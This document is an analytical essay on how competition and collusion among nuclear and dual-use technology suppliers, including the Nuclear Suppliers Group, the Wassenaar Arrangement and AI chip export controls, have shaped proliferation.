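By the mid-1970s West Germany and Italy were selling too. Besides reactors, several buyers wanted enrichment or reprocessing plants, which diplomats call sensitive because they can make bomb material. A supplier willing to include such a plant in the deal had an advantage over one that refused.

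Brazil's military government wanted the complete fuel cycle, from uranium mining to reprocessing. It had bought its first power reactor from the American firm Westinghouse, but the United States would not export enrichment or reprocessing plants, and in 1974 it cast doubt on future deliveries of reactor fuel. West Germany was willing to export the plants, and in June 1975 it signed an agreement with Brazil that covered up to eight large reactors, uranium exploration, fuel manufacture, an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. West German industry mainly wanted the reactor orders, and the offer of the other plants helped to win them. West Germany refused American demands to cancel the deal, although the exports went ahead under IAEA safeguards and in 1977 it said it would license no more reprocessing plants. Brazil then ran short of money, and the German enrichment process proved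 uneconomic. Brazil finished one of the eight reactors, in 2000, and never built the reprocessing plant. In the meantime, its navy had developed its own centrifuges outside safeguards.

Pakistan wanted plutonium, and it had launched a weapons programme eleven months before its only power reactor started up. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that reprocessing is hard to justify economically for a small nuclear energy programme. France nevertheless agreed in 1974 to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. French officials told the other suppliers that they had considerably tightened the safeguards on the plant, but Presidents Ford and Carter both pressed France to cancel the deal. France pulled out in 1978, after its engineers had handed over much of the design. By then Pakistan was already working on enrichment, and it made its first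 bombs from uranium.

South Korea wanted at least the option of building a nuclear bomb. In 1969 President Nixon had told American allies to do more for their own defence, which alarmed President Park Chung-hee. His government approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for heavy-water reactors, which suit plutonium production better than American designs. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, worried that exporters "in their competitive zeal to make a sale" would not insist on proper safeguards.

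Washington pressed every party to the deal. It persuaded Canada to threaten to withhold its reactors unless Seoul gave up the French plant. It warned Seoul that it would cut off funding for the American reactors already on order and end all nuclear trade. France promised to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Seoul began to back down in January 1976, and the sale collapsed that year. Until then, American intelligence had thought South Korea could have a nuclear weapon within ten years.

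France's condition resembles the payments to followers in the three-supplier example. The United States could meet it because it had only one seller of the plant to satisfy. Miller counts the sales to Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea, along with proposed exports to Iran and Taiwan, as cases in which American pressure wholly or partly succeeded, by stopping the export or tightening the safeguards.

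### When sellers compete and when they collude

Gheorghe uses this history to build a general theory of why only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons. A buyer cannot purchase from every supplier, so when one wins an order, the others lose it. In her account, suppliers care mainly about their market share, and a buyer exploits this by inviting bids. With ten suppliers to choose from, it can set any of 210 groups of four against one another. Even when a buyer negotiates with a single supplier, both know that the buyer could go elsewhere.

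Competition among nuclear suppliers helps a buyer's weapons programme. Lower prices leave the buyer more money for military work, and suppliers may compete by offering a bigger reactor, which yields more plutonium. Most importantly, suppliers relax their conditions of use, because a supplier known for strict enforcement loses contracts to less scrupulous rivals.

Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters" because they want to stop this. Their best instrument is a cartel whose members refuse to sell sensitive plants to countries that lack them and require inspections of whatever else they sell. If every member offers the same terms, a buyer can't get better ones by going to another member. She argues that sanctions and military strikes are poor substitutes because a determined country can replace what it has lost as long as somebody will sell to it.

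The balance of power determines whether the great powers can form such a cartel. Bitter rivals have reasons to undermine each other's controls. The more great powers there are, the harder it is for them to agree on rules and on punishments for breaking them. When there are only two, each can at least police the suppliers in its own camp. A single dominant power needs no rival's consent and can pressure other states to comply. Gheorghe therefore expects proliferation to be slowest under one great power and fastest under several hostile ones. The record up to 2014 includes three of the situations she describes.

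| Period | Great powers | Rivalry between them | Expected control of the market | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two | Intense | Weak | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two | Mild | Strong | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | None | Very strong | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up |

Gheorghe used documents from twenty archives to identify the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the NSG began to meet in 1975. The number of countries seeking a bomb, or the means to build one quickly, began to fall soon afterwards.

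The totals in the table make the evidence for the theory look somewhat stronger than it is, because they include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. All three had the bomb by 1952, before Atoms for Peace and with little help from any market. Without them, four states acquired nuclear weapons in the 21 years from 1954 to 1974 and two in the next 16. The rate still fell, as the theory predicts, from about one every five years to one every eight, but this comparison rests on very few cases.

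Gheorghe also examines three buyers. India bought freely while the superpowers were at odds, South Korea came to the market just as it was closing, and Romania faced both conditions. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted the means to build a bomb at short notice, and he collected bids from both sides of the Cold War. Canada's offer of power reactors was so generous that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. It negotiated with American and French firms and in 1978 bought from the French, who charged less and asked for less intrusive inspections. Romanian scientists extracted plutonium in 1985. But Ceaușescu had stopped buying nuclear technology from the West after 1978 because he feared having inspectors in all his facilities, and the government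 that followed his overthrow in 1989 settled for civilian nuclear power.

It is unclear how much of this the cartel achieved. France sold Romania the hot cells in the same year that the NSG published its guidelines, and the fall of a dictator explains Romania's change of policy at least as well as American dominance does. The United States and Canada, acting on their own account, made the decisive threats to South Korea. Gheorghe calls the NSG of the 1970s highly effective, but Stewart thinks it became a working regime only in the 1990s.

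Calling the years 1975 to 1990 "mild" is also questionable, since they include the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the missile crisis in Europe. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* argues that the NSG nonetheless avoided geostrategic confrontation until the 1990s. If so, a shared fear of proliferation did more than good relations to hold the suppliers together.

Early (2020) offers two simpler explanations for the decline in *Article Review 136*. First, the non-proliferation regime grew stronger as governments added treaties, nuclear-weapon-free zones and a Security Council resolution that requires every country to control its exports. Second, suppliers learned from experience. They shared nuclear technology freely when it was new, but the case of India showed them the risk, and they are unlikely to be so generous again. Both explanations imply that restraint will last, while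 Gheorghe predicts a sharp rise in proliferation as American dominance gives way to rivalry among several powers. She names Saudi Arabia as the buyer to watch, since it could turn to China if the United States and Russia attached strict conditions. Early thinks it will take ten to twenty years to see who is right.

### Does nuclear help spread the bomb?

Looser terms are dangerous only if what suppliers sell helps buyers build weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

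Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked at a much narrower category. He counted a country as receiving sensitive assistance if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Twelve countries qualified. His main statistical model uses 5,901 country-year observations from 156 countries between 1945 and 2000, and adjusts for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. In this model, sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

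These estimates are very imprecise. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a little over twice the risk to about 28 times the risk. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The other nine recipients of such assistance had not built a bomb by 2000, although North Korea tested one in 2006. The result still held when Kroenig dropped each of the three successful recipients in turn.

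A harder problem is that governments determined to get the bomb seek help, so receiving it may partly reflect their determination. Kroenig compared recipients with countries that were similar in wealth, regional rivalries and other measured factors, and found an even larger effect, of more than 1,200%. But this matching cannot account for how badly a government wants a weapon. The smaller estimate for countries that already had weapons programmes is probably the better guide, although even those countries differed in how hard they tried.

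Other scholars doubt that foreign help matters so much. Alexander Montgomery has argued that recipients still struggle without the practical know-how gained through long experience. Scott Kemp has shown that a country with modest technical skills can build its own centrifuges, which would limit what any supplier could achieve by refusing to sell. Fuhrmann's article also led to a published exchange, with Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responding to his argument in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

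Miller presents the main challenge to the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons. He compared countries with and without power reactors from 1954 to 2000. Those with a reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, against 0.20% for the rest. After he controlled for wealth and industry, the gap shrank to about 40% higher odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When he counted only reactors in operation, the rate was slightly lower in countries that had them. Success rates were also similar, as four of the nine countries that sought the bomb with a power programme got it, compared with three of the eight that sought it without one.

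Miller admits that his tests have limited statistical power, and his percentages are based on only about fifteen new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with reactors running or under construction. His explanation is that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but also creates political obstacles, because it attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors and makes the country's electricity supply vulnerable to sanctions.

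Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors such as CIRUS, so his results are somewhat reassuring about selling inspected power stations but give no reassurance about selling research reactors without safeguards. Kroenig's findings and the physics both suggest that supplying sensitive plants makes proliferation more likely, though nobody can say with confidence how large the effect is.

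### Selling for influence

None of these statistics shows that suppliers helped others because they were competing for business, and Kroenig thinks this was mostly not the motive for sensitive assistance. *Exporting the Bomb* disputes the common view that states sell such technology out of a desperate need for hard currency. Suppliers often charged little or nothing. Kroenig finds that a state is more likely to help if it shares an enemy with the recipient, if it is weak relative to the recipient and so has less power to lose from another nuclear state, and if the superpowers have little leverage over it. The Soviet Union lent China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

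Strategy also matters in the civilian trade. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann finds that states use nuclear cooperation to strengthen friendly countries, but finds very little evidence that concern about proliferation guides their choice of partners. Lantis, however, finds that economic competition shaped suppliers' bids at least as much as strategic goals did in the agreements they negotiated during the revival of interest in nuclear power in the 2000s.

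Selling a nuclear power station gives the supplier unusually strong influence over the buyer, because the plant runs for decades and the buyer usually needs foreign fuel, parts and expertise throughout. Russia, for example, offered Belarus up to $10 billion in credit for its first nuclear plant, which tied a neighbouring government to Moscow for most of the century. As early as 1957, a US National Security Council report quoted by Miller argued that American pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear exports would help to win acceptance of safeguards. The Soviet Union likewise used fuel supplies to keep control of its clients' nuclear programmes.

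Suppliers with this motive have a security reason to compete. Both superpowers wanted to sell to India partly because each feared that the other would do too little to keep India from building a bomb. A supplier that refuses to sell on principle loses both the order and the leverage that comes with it, including the power to threaten a cut-off, which the United States used against South Korea. Compensation can make up for lost profit, as France expected it to, but it cannot so easily replace leverage over another country's electricity supply.

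## One member can block agreement

A common rule would stop suppliers from undercutting one another on safeguards only if it covered every supplier that could take the order. A group of suppliers therefore has good reason to admit them all, since a major supplier outside the group can sell what the members refuse to sell. But if the group works by consensus, each government it admits can block agreement on the rule.

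Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting any given proposal, independently of the others. A group of 7 would then adopt about 87% of proposals, a group of 15 about 74%, and a group of 48, the present size of the NSG, only 38%. Real governments don't decide independently. Allies tend to agree, so a large group of them would reach agreement more often than these figures suggest. But a single government that always objects blocks every proposal in a group of any size, so which governments a group admits matters more than how many.

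A hold-out is a state that blocks a rule the other suppliers would accept. The others can weaken the rule until the hold-out accepts it, drop it, or write it into their own laws and leave the hold-out free to sell. Going ahead without the hold-out loses little if it makes nothing the buyer wants, but may achieve nothing if it makes exactly what the buyer wants.

### The first seven members

India tested its nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Ten weeks later, Henry Kissinger and his planning staff at the State Department came up with the idea of a meeting of nuclear suppliers. The Zangger Committee already existed, but it had agreed on only a limited list, and its work rested on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France had not joined. Charles Van Doren, a senior American official, told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the treaty. This account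 comes from Stewart's 2025 study of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which relies mainly on British government files.

The State Department wanted a small group because it would be more likely to agree. It invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and the seven began meeting in London in 1975. In its invitation, the United States suggested that suppliers require IAEA safeguards on what they sold, insist on physical protection against theft, show special restraint over enrichment and reprocessing plants, and set stricter terms for sales to unstable regions. France made clear at the outset that it would not agree to any institution that formalised the results. The others accepted this because a group without France would have left out a country that was selling reprocessing plants.

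The members faced the same trade-off when they discussed enlargement. Britain wanted to bring in the Netherlands, its partner in the enrichment company Urenco. The Americans were sympathetic but feared that newcomers would reopen what the seven had settled. They also worried that the Dutch would want to restrict enrichment technology to parties to the treaty, which France would reject as discriminatory. The group therefore settled most of the text first and then admitted countries likely to accept it. In November 1975 the seven agreed to invite Italy, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Poland and Switzerland followed.

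Some suppliers were left out for reasons that had little to do with their exports. The members did not invite Australia because inviting one uranium seller would have meant inviting others, such as South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The United States hesitated to invite Brazil partly because it did not want to discuss Brazilian matters in front of the Soviet Union.

The seven agreed quickly on a trigger list and on most of the conditions of sale. The IAEA published the result in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments. Under these guidelines, a buyer without nuclear weapons had to promise not to use its purchases for a nuclear explosion. It also had to protect them physically, accept safeguards on them and pass them on only under similar assurances. A country that bought an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. Suppliers promised restraint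 in selling sensitive plants, but did not define how much. The guidelines did not apply to sales to the recognised nuclear powers, several of which took part in the talks and were buyers as well as sellers.

### France and full-scope safeguards

The guidelines left out the condition that Canada, Britain and the United States most wanted, which was that a buyer accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities (full-scope safeguards). By September 1975 the British believed that four of the seven governments favoured this condition and that two more would accept it if France did.

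French policy still followed Charles de Gaulle, who had kept the country out of arrangements that might limit its independence. France regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. The treaty requires full-scope safeguards of its members without nuclear weapons, so demanding them from every buyer would have imposed its terms on countries that, like France, had declined to sign it. French officials said they would harmonise rules so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage from laxer ones, but they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom.

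France's refusal looks more like disagreement than free-riding. A free-rider in the three-supplier example would sign a ban that reliably bound its competitors, but France turned down a rule that the other six were ready to accept. Commerce may still have played a part, because the countries that would have refused full inspection included some of France's customers. The evidence also comes largely from what French officials told British officials, and the French had good reason to present a commercial interest as a principle.

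To get round the objection, British officials proposed a rule of "contamination" in August 1975, under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. Inspection would then have spread through a buyer's nuclear industry without anyone having to demand full coverage at the start. The Americans doubted that France would like this much better, but they hoped the prospect of it would make a compromise look attractive, in which only countries that bought sensitive plants would have to accept full-scope safeguards. France accepted neither proposal. At the end of November it agreed to guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards, after asking for confirmation that they would treat members and non-members of the treaty alike.

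### Why the meetings stopped

Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, had a narrower non-proliferation goal than his predecessor. He wanted to stop reprocessing everywhere. He ended American plans for civilian reprocessing, arguing that uranium was plentiful enough to use fuel once and then store it. Other governments disagreed, so his administration proposed an international evaluation of the nuclear fuel cycle, a large technical study of which fuels and reactors could supply energy with the least risk of proliferation.

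The study suited Washington because it might persuade countries on economic grounds not to reprocess, and nobody had to change an export rule in the meantime. The administration also had a more urgent request, that France cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. By Stewart's account, the Americans felt they had pushed France as far as they could. Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy for Carter, later told Stewart that the study had in effect kicked the safeguards dispute "into the long grass".

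The full group met on 20 and 21 September 1977, agreed to publish its guidelines, and did not meet again until March 1991. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted to continue. France was opposed, but French officials told the British that they would not stand in the way if the others generally wanted a meeting. They saw little chance of improving the guidelines and expected another meeting to revive complaints from developing countries that the suppliers were ganging up on them. Others thought it prudent to wait until after the treaty's review conference in 1980.

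Nye had foreseen part of the problem when he warned the British that publishing the guidelines and admitting more members might let France argue that the group had finished its work. The fuel-cycle study then ended without finding a technical fix for proliferation or showing that reprocessing was useless, so it gave the suppliers no new basis for agreement. The group had no secretariat or fixed meeting schedule, so it could lapse without anyone deciding to abolish it.

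France had objected to one rule, but the lapse stopped work on everything else. The members had already identified dual-use goods, which they called "grey areas", as a problem, but had not discussed them seriously. When Britain discovered that Pakistan was buying such goods for its centrifuges, it had to approach the other manufacturing countries separately. In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee instead, because the committee had more members and drew its authority from a treaty. But the committee dealt only with specially designed nuclear equipment, so it was poorly suited to controlling goods with ordinary industrial uses.

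Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated dual-use controls in the 1980s if it had kept meeting, even without a settlement on safeguards. That is plausible, since France's objections to the treaty gave it no particular reason to oppose a list of pumps and electrical parts. But meetings alone might not have been enough. France preferred informal approaches, and in 1978 a British trade official accepted controls on a single type of component reluctantly, out of concern for non-nuclear trade. Governments would have had to overcome that reluctance for dozens of items.

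### What the suppliers agreed in 1992

The Netherlands hosted the first new meeting in The Hague in March 1991. The organisers called it informal, partly to satisfy Moscow, whose representative in Vienna had argued that a revived group should include large customers such as India. Moscow dropped the point when the British asked about it. A working group then met four times to draft controls on dual-use goods, and the members adopted the main reforms in Warsaw in early April 1992.

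| Subject | Guidelines published in 1978 | After the 1992 reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the buyer's country | On the supplied items and what they produce | On all nuclear material and facilities |
| Dual-use goods | No controls | A separate list with its own guidelines |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | "Restraint" | Still "restraint" |
| Denied licences | No system for sharing them | Notices to the other members |
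| Meetings | None planned | At least one a year |

The safeguards rule had exceptions for exports needed to keep a reactor safe and for existing contracts, and members later quarrelled over what these exceptions covered. In 2008 the group also exempted India from the rule. Members could not agree on anything beyond their old formula for enrichment and reprocessing, and the subject stayed on the agenda for most of the next two decades.

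Denial notices, which members use to tell one another about licences they have refused, made it harder for a buyer to shop around. In the repeated version of the three-supplier game, cooperation became harder the longer cheating went undiscovered. A notice helps before any cheating happens, because it alerts the other suppliers before the buyer reaches them. It also gives them some evidence that a competitor does turn business away. Notices are more useful the faster they circulate, and complaints about slow circulation in the early 1990s led the members to set up a computerised system.

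Members issue notices for refusals but not for sales, so a member that approves the first request it receives issues no notice. Reitmann adds that members now share less information because several of them regard one another as geopolitical competitors. The IAEA has long wanted access to the notices, which could help its inspectors spot secret programmes, but the members cannot reach consensus on granting it. Some fear that sharing the data would expose commercial secrets.

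### Shock or slow convergence?

The usual explanation for the revival is Iraq. Stewart considers the discovery of its secret nuclear programme the main reason the suppliers met again, and Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, credited the Gulf War with much of the support for an early agreement. Thorne also denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the dual-use problem, which governments had known about for years.

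The Iraqi case explains the dual-use list much better than it explains the safeguards rule. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted full-scope safeguards, so it would have met the new condition of supply, but it had exploited the lack of controls on ordinary industrial goods. Reitmann notes that the case led members to adopt a further principle in 1994, under which they authorise a sale only if they are satisfied that it will not contribute to proliferation, whatever treaties the buyer has signed.

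The dates also count against treating the safeguards rule as a reaction to Iraq. France had indicated by March 1991 that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering the treaty, and the international inspectors who exposed the scale of Iraq's programme began work there only in May. Governments already knew that Iraq was buying nuclear-related goods illicitly, so the war may have influenced French thinking before the inspections started. But the end of the Cold War had also weakened the case for de Gaulle's policy, and France risked losing credibility on disarmament if it stayed outside the treaty. France formally acceded in August 1992, four months after the Warsaw meeting, which means that its earlier change of policy had removed the obstacle.

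Other members had been moving towards the rule for much longer. The United States wrote it into law in 1978, Germany later adopted it, and by 1992 most members had announced some version. British officials reported after Warsaw that the terms had varied and that implementation had been "patchy". A common standard was therefore an improvement, but it largely generalised what members already did. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had also called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards, before Iraq's programme came to light.

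Neither explanation is enough alone. India's 1974 test was also a shock, and it led to a meeting within a year but did not change France's position on safeguards. National policies converged throughout the 1980s, but nobody reconvened the group. The safeguards rule was probably ready for adoption by 1990 and needed an occasion, while the dual-use list probably needed the shock of Iraq to overcome commercial resistance. The Gulf War, the end of the Cold War and France's change of mind all fell within about two years, so it is impossible to tell from this one case how much each contributed.

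### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement deliberately admitted Russia. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's members planned its successor while working to remove obstacles to Russia's purchases of high technology. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says the arrangement was part of a wider American effort to draw the former Soviet bloc into a cooperative order. Russia was suspicious but willing to try. China produced so little that the founders felt they could leave it out. Even so, the negotiations took almost three years.

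Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its membership to block additions to the control list. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that Russia was doing the same in the missile suppliers' body and the NSG. They considered this arguably the most serious problem facing the regimes. Russia has also kept out new members, as The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports.

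France in the 1970s objected to a particular rule but wanted the rest of the guidelines to work. Russia, however, is itself a target of its fellow members' controls. It needs foreign electronics and machine tools for its war, and longer control lists would make them harder to get. No compromise text would satisfy a government in that position, because it benefits from fewer controls on the goods it buys.

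Members still agree on some changes to the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, ceramic composites and parachutes. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. The European Commission (2025) nonetheless blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the regimes made in 2024. The entries that failed to win agreement include those most relevant to AI, on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

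In January 2024, American and European officials discussed two possible remedies: expelling Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one" (WorldECR, *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime*, 2024). Expulsion would be difficult because the arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia would presumably have to agree. Bromley and Maletta report that proposals for alternative bodies have won little support, which they take as a sign that governments still find the existing ones useful.

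Russia also still takes part in the discussions. In *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a consultancy's briefing from May 2026, Mariani mentions reports that Russia uses the arrangement's information exchanges to gather intelligence, but gives no evidence. Even the suspicion does harm, because members will submit less information if they expect an adversary to read it.

### Parallel national lists

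Experts from the member countries still discuss proposals in Vienna, but when Russia refuses its consent, governments that support a proposal can write much the same text into their own laws. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states did so in 2025. The items they added include equipment for making advanced chips, industrial 3D printers, and quantum computers.

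At first each country acted separately. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's summary, names seven EU countries with national lists: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Britain and Canada had similar controls by mid-2024. The lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage, and buyers might exploit these differences, as Iraq had exploited gaps between national chemical controls in the 1980s. The other twenty EU countries were a larger gap, because a firm in any of them might need no licence to export a machine that the seven controlled.

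EU law already offered a partial remedy. A member state that adopts a national control list notifies the European Commission, which publishes all such lists together. Any other member state may then require a licence for an item on one of those lists (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Small governments can therefore control an item without drafting their own technical entries, but they are not required to do so. In April 2025 the Commission recommended that member states coordinate before they adopt new national controls.

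The Commission went further in September 2025, when it put items that Russia had blocked directly into the EU's common list. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that this was the Commission's first such step without international consensus since the invasion. Until then, the Commission had updated the list mainly to copy what the regimes had decided. In a July 2026 report, it said that its updates also reflect commitments that EU countries have made, as members of Wassenaar, to control additional items uniformly, so an agreement among willing members takes the place of a decision by all of them.

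The latest update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a trade-software company, lists new entries for EUV lithography equipment, machines that clean single wafers, and tools that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in advanced chips. The update also covers equipment for the masks that carry the circuit pattern in EUV machines. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it also covers some advanced computing chips and the assemblies that contain them. The EU list numbers the blocked items in a "500" series, separate from the entries the regimes have adopted. All 27 countries must now require a licence for them, including the twenty that had no national list.

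These controls may spread beyond Europe. Reitmann observes that many countries outside the regimes base their laws on the EU regulation, because copying a tested list is easier than writing one. A country that adopts the current version will also adopt controls that Russia vetoed.

The workaround succeeds for chips because Russia is not an alternative source of them. A Chinese factory that cannot buy a Dutch lithography machine cannot buy a Russian one instead, so Russia's veto affects the common list but not the supply. The same method would work badly in the nuclear trade because Russia is one of the world's main exporters of reactors and fuel. If the other suppliers adopted a stricter rule without it, their customers could buy from Russia instead.

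Parallel national lists also need someone to coordinate them. Bromley and Maletta warn that controls adopted outside the regimes disrupt the shared work of assessing technologies and comparing national practice. The United States used to lead that work, but in March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced working-level contact with foreign governments. The EU can keep its own members' lists aligned, but it has no comparable way to make sure that the American, British, Japanese and Korean lists change together.

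Whether to admit China is a harder version of the choice the founders faced. China belongs to the NSG and applied to join the other three regimes in the 2000s, but the applications stalled because members worried about its proliferation record. It is now a major producer of many dual-use goods that Wassenaar members control, and it has built an extensive export control system. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members review the applications, in the hope of bringing Chinese controls closer to common standards. Admitting China could close a large gap in the controls on conventional weapons technology, but it would also give the main target of the chip controls a veto over every future control list entry on chips.

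## Leaks through the least careful supplier

France and Russia weakened common rules by withholding their consent. A government can do as much damage by accepting a rule and then failing to check its exports, or by never joining the body that made the rule. If denial is a weakest-link good, one such country is enough to undo the restraint of all the others. Pakistan's purchases for its centrifuge programme in the 1970s nearly fit this pattern. AI chip smuggling fits it less well, because the number of chips that get through matters.

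### Britain and the inverters

The rotor of a uranium centrifuge has to spin much faster than a motor running on mains electricity can drive it. An inverter makes this possible by raising the frequency of the supply above the standard 50 or 60 hertz. Inverters also run lifts and many other machines, but only those with an unusually high operating frequency suit a centrifuge plant. The NSG's dual-use list now sets the threshold at 600 hertz, but the group had no such list in the mid-1970s.

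A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco. According to Stewart, he passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974, returned the next year to run the enrichment programme, and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to equip it. As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, and they inferred that it was building centrifuges.

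Britain could control inverters alone, ask a few other governments to do the same, or seek a common rule for all goods of this kind. A common rule needed a forum, and the NSG stopped meeting in September 1977. Britain therefore began alone. After officials met the manufacturer Emerson, it had decided by October 1978 to require export licences for inverters. A Department of Trade official reluctantly agreed, but wanted licences refused only if the inverters could work with centrifuges and the buyer was likely to use them for that purpose. He also thought it essential to persuade other countries to follow.

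Officials then approached other governments one at a time. They knew of inverter manufacturers in the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, and thought there might be some in Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy. They did not approach the Soviet Union, China, India, Spain, South Korea or Brazil, although they believed all six could make inverters. Moscow was generally tough on proliferation, but Britain's main concern in Pakistan was to keep the country from moving closer to the Soviet Union, and officials feared that Moscow would exploit a request for help. The parallel American campaign against the Pakistani programme still concentrated on reprocessing.

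Pakistan had working centrifuges in 1978, the year Britain decided on its control. Stewart finds that coordinating controls on particular goods took several years and that coverage remained uneven through the 1980s. A prompt joint ban probably would not have stopped the programme. By 1980 Pakistani agents were buying inverter components through Montreal instead of complete inverters, and a centrifuge plant needs many other things. But a ban in 1976 would have come before Pakistan had a working centrifuge, when its engineers were least able to make substitutes.

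So many governments had to agree because a single willing manufacturer could supply a whole plant. One inverter can drive dozens of centrifuges, so a plant needs perhaps a few hundred. If all eleven governments that Britain approached had refused to sell, Pakistan could still have tried Spain or Brazil. That would have taken longer, and the inverters might have been worse, so the eleven refusals would have had some value even though they could not have kept Pakistan from getting inverters.

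### Iraq, Khan's customers and Resolution 1540

Some of Iraq's careless suppliers were in NSG member states. During the 1980s it bought machine tools, special steels and advice from centrifuge engineers in Western Europe, much of it in West Germany. In 1987 Iraqi buyers took over Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry. Britain had spent years trying to stop inverter shipments around the world, but its ministers kept approving the company's lathe exports to Iraq despite intelligence that arms factories would use them, chiefly to make shells.

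The dual-use list of 1992 gave the NSG's members a common set of goods to watch, but it did not restrict exports by countries outside the group. Khan had already become a seller. His network supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from the late 1980s, and later to North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made components to order, and traders in Dubai forwarded them. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Malaysian police reported that those running the factory believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

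Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the NSG, and neither had a comprehensive export control law. The network also used firms in Turkey and South Africa, which were members, so membership did not guarantee careful checking.

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control the export, transit and re-export of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to penalise violations. This approach was new because it bound careless countries without persuading them to join a suppliers' group, where each would have gained a veto. The NSG adopted its catch-all rule the same year, which helped with unlisted goods such as inverter parts.

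The resolution requires states to pass a law, but it does not give them customs officers who can recognize a centrifuge part. Its oversight committee collects national reports and arranges assistance but cannot punish a government that does little. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the resolution. Stewart's finding that many states never fully implemented such resolutions suggests that Malaysia was far from the slowest.

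### How many AI chips have reached China

Resolution 1540 covers weapons of mass destruction, so it does not oblige governments to stop AI chips. The American controls depend on American law and on voluntary help from other countries. To divert chips, a company usually buys them in a country where it can lawfully receive them, then sends them on to China under a false description. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to trace 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only about $13.4 million, but the group counted just the chips that the records explicitly mentioned.

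Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best current estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power for AI.

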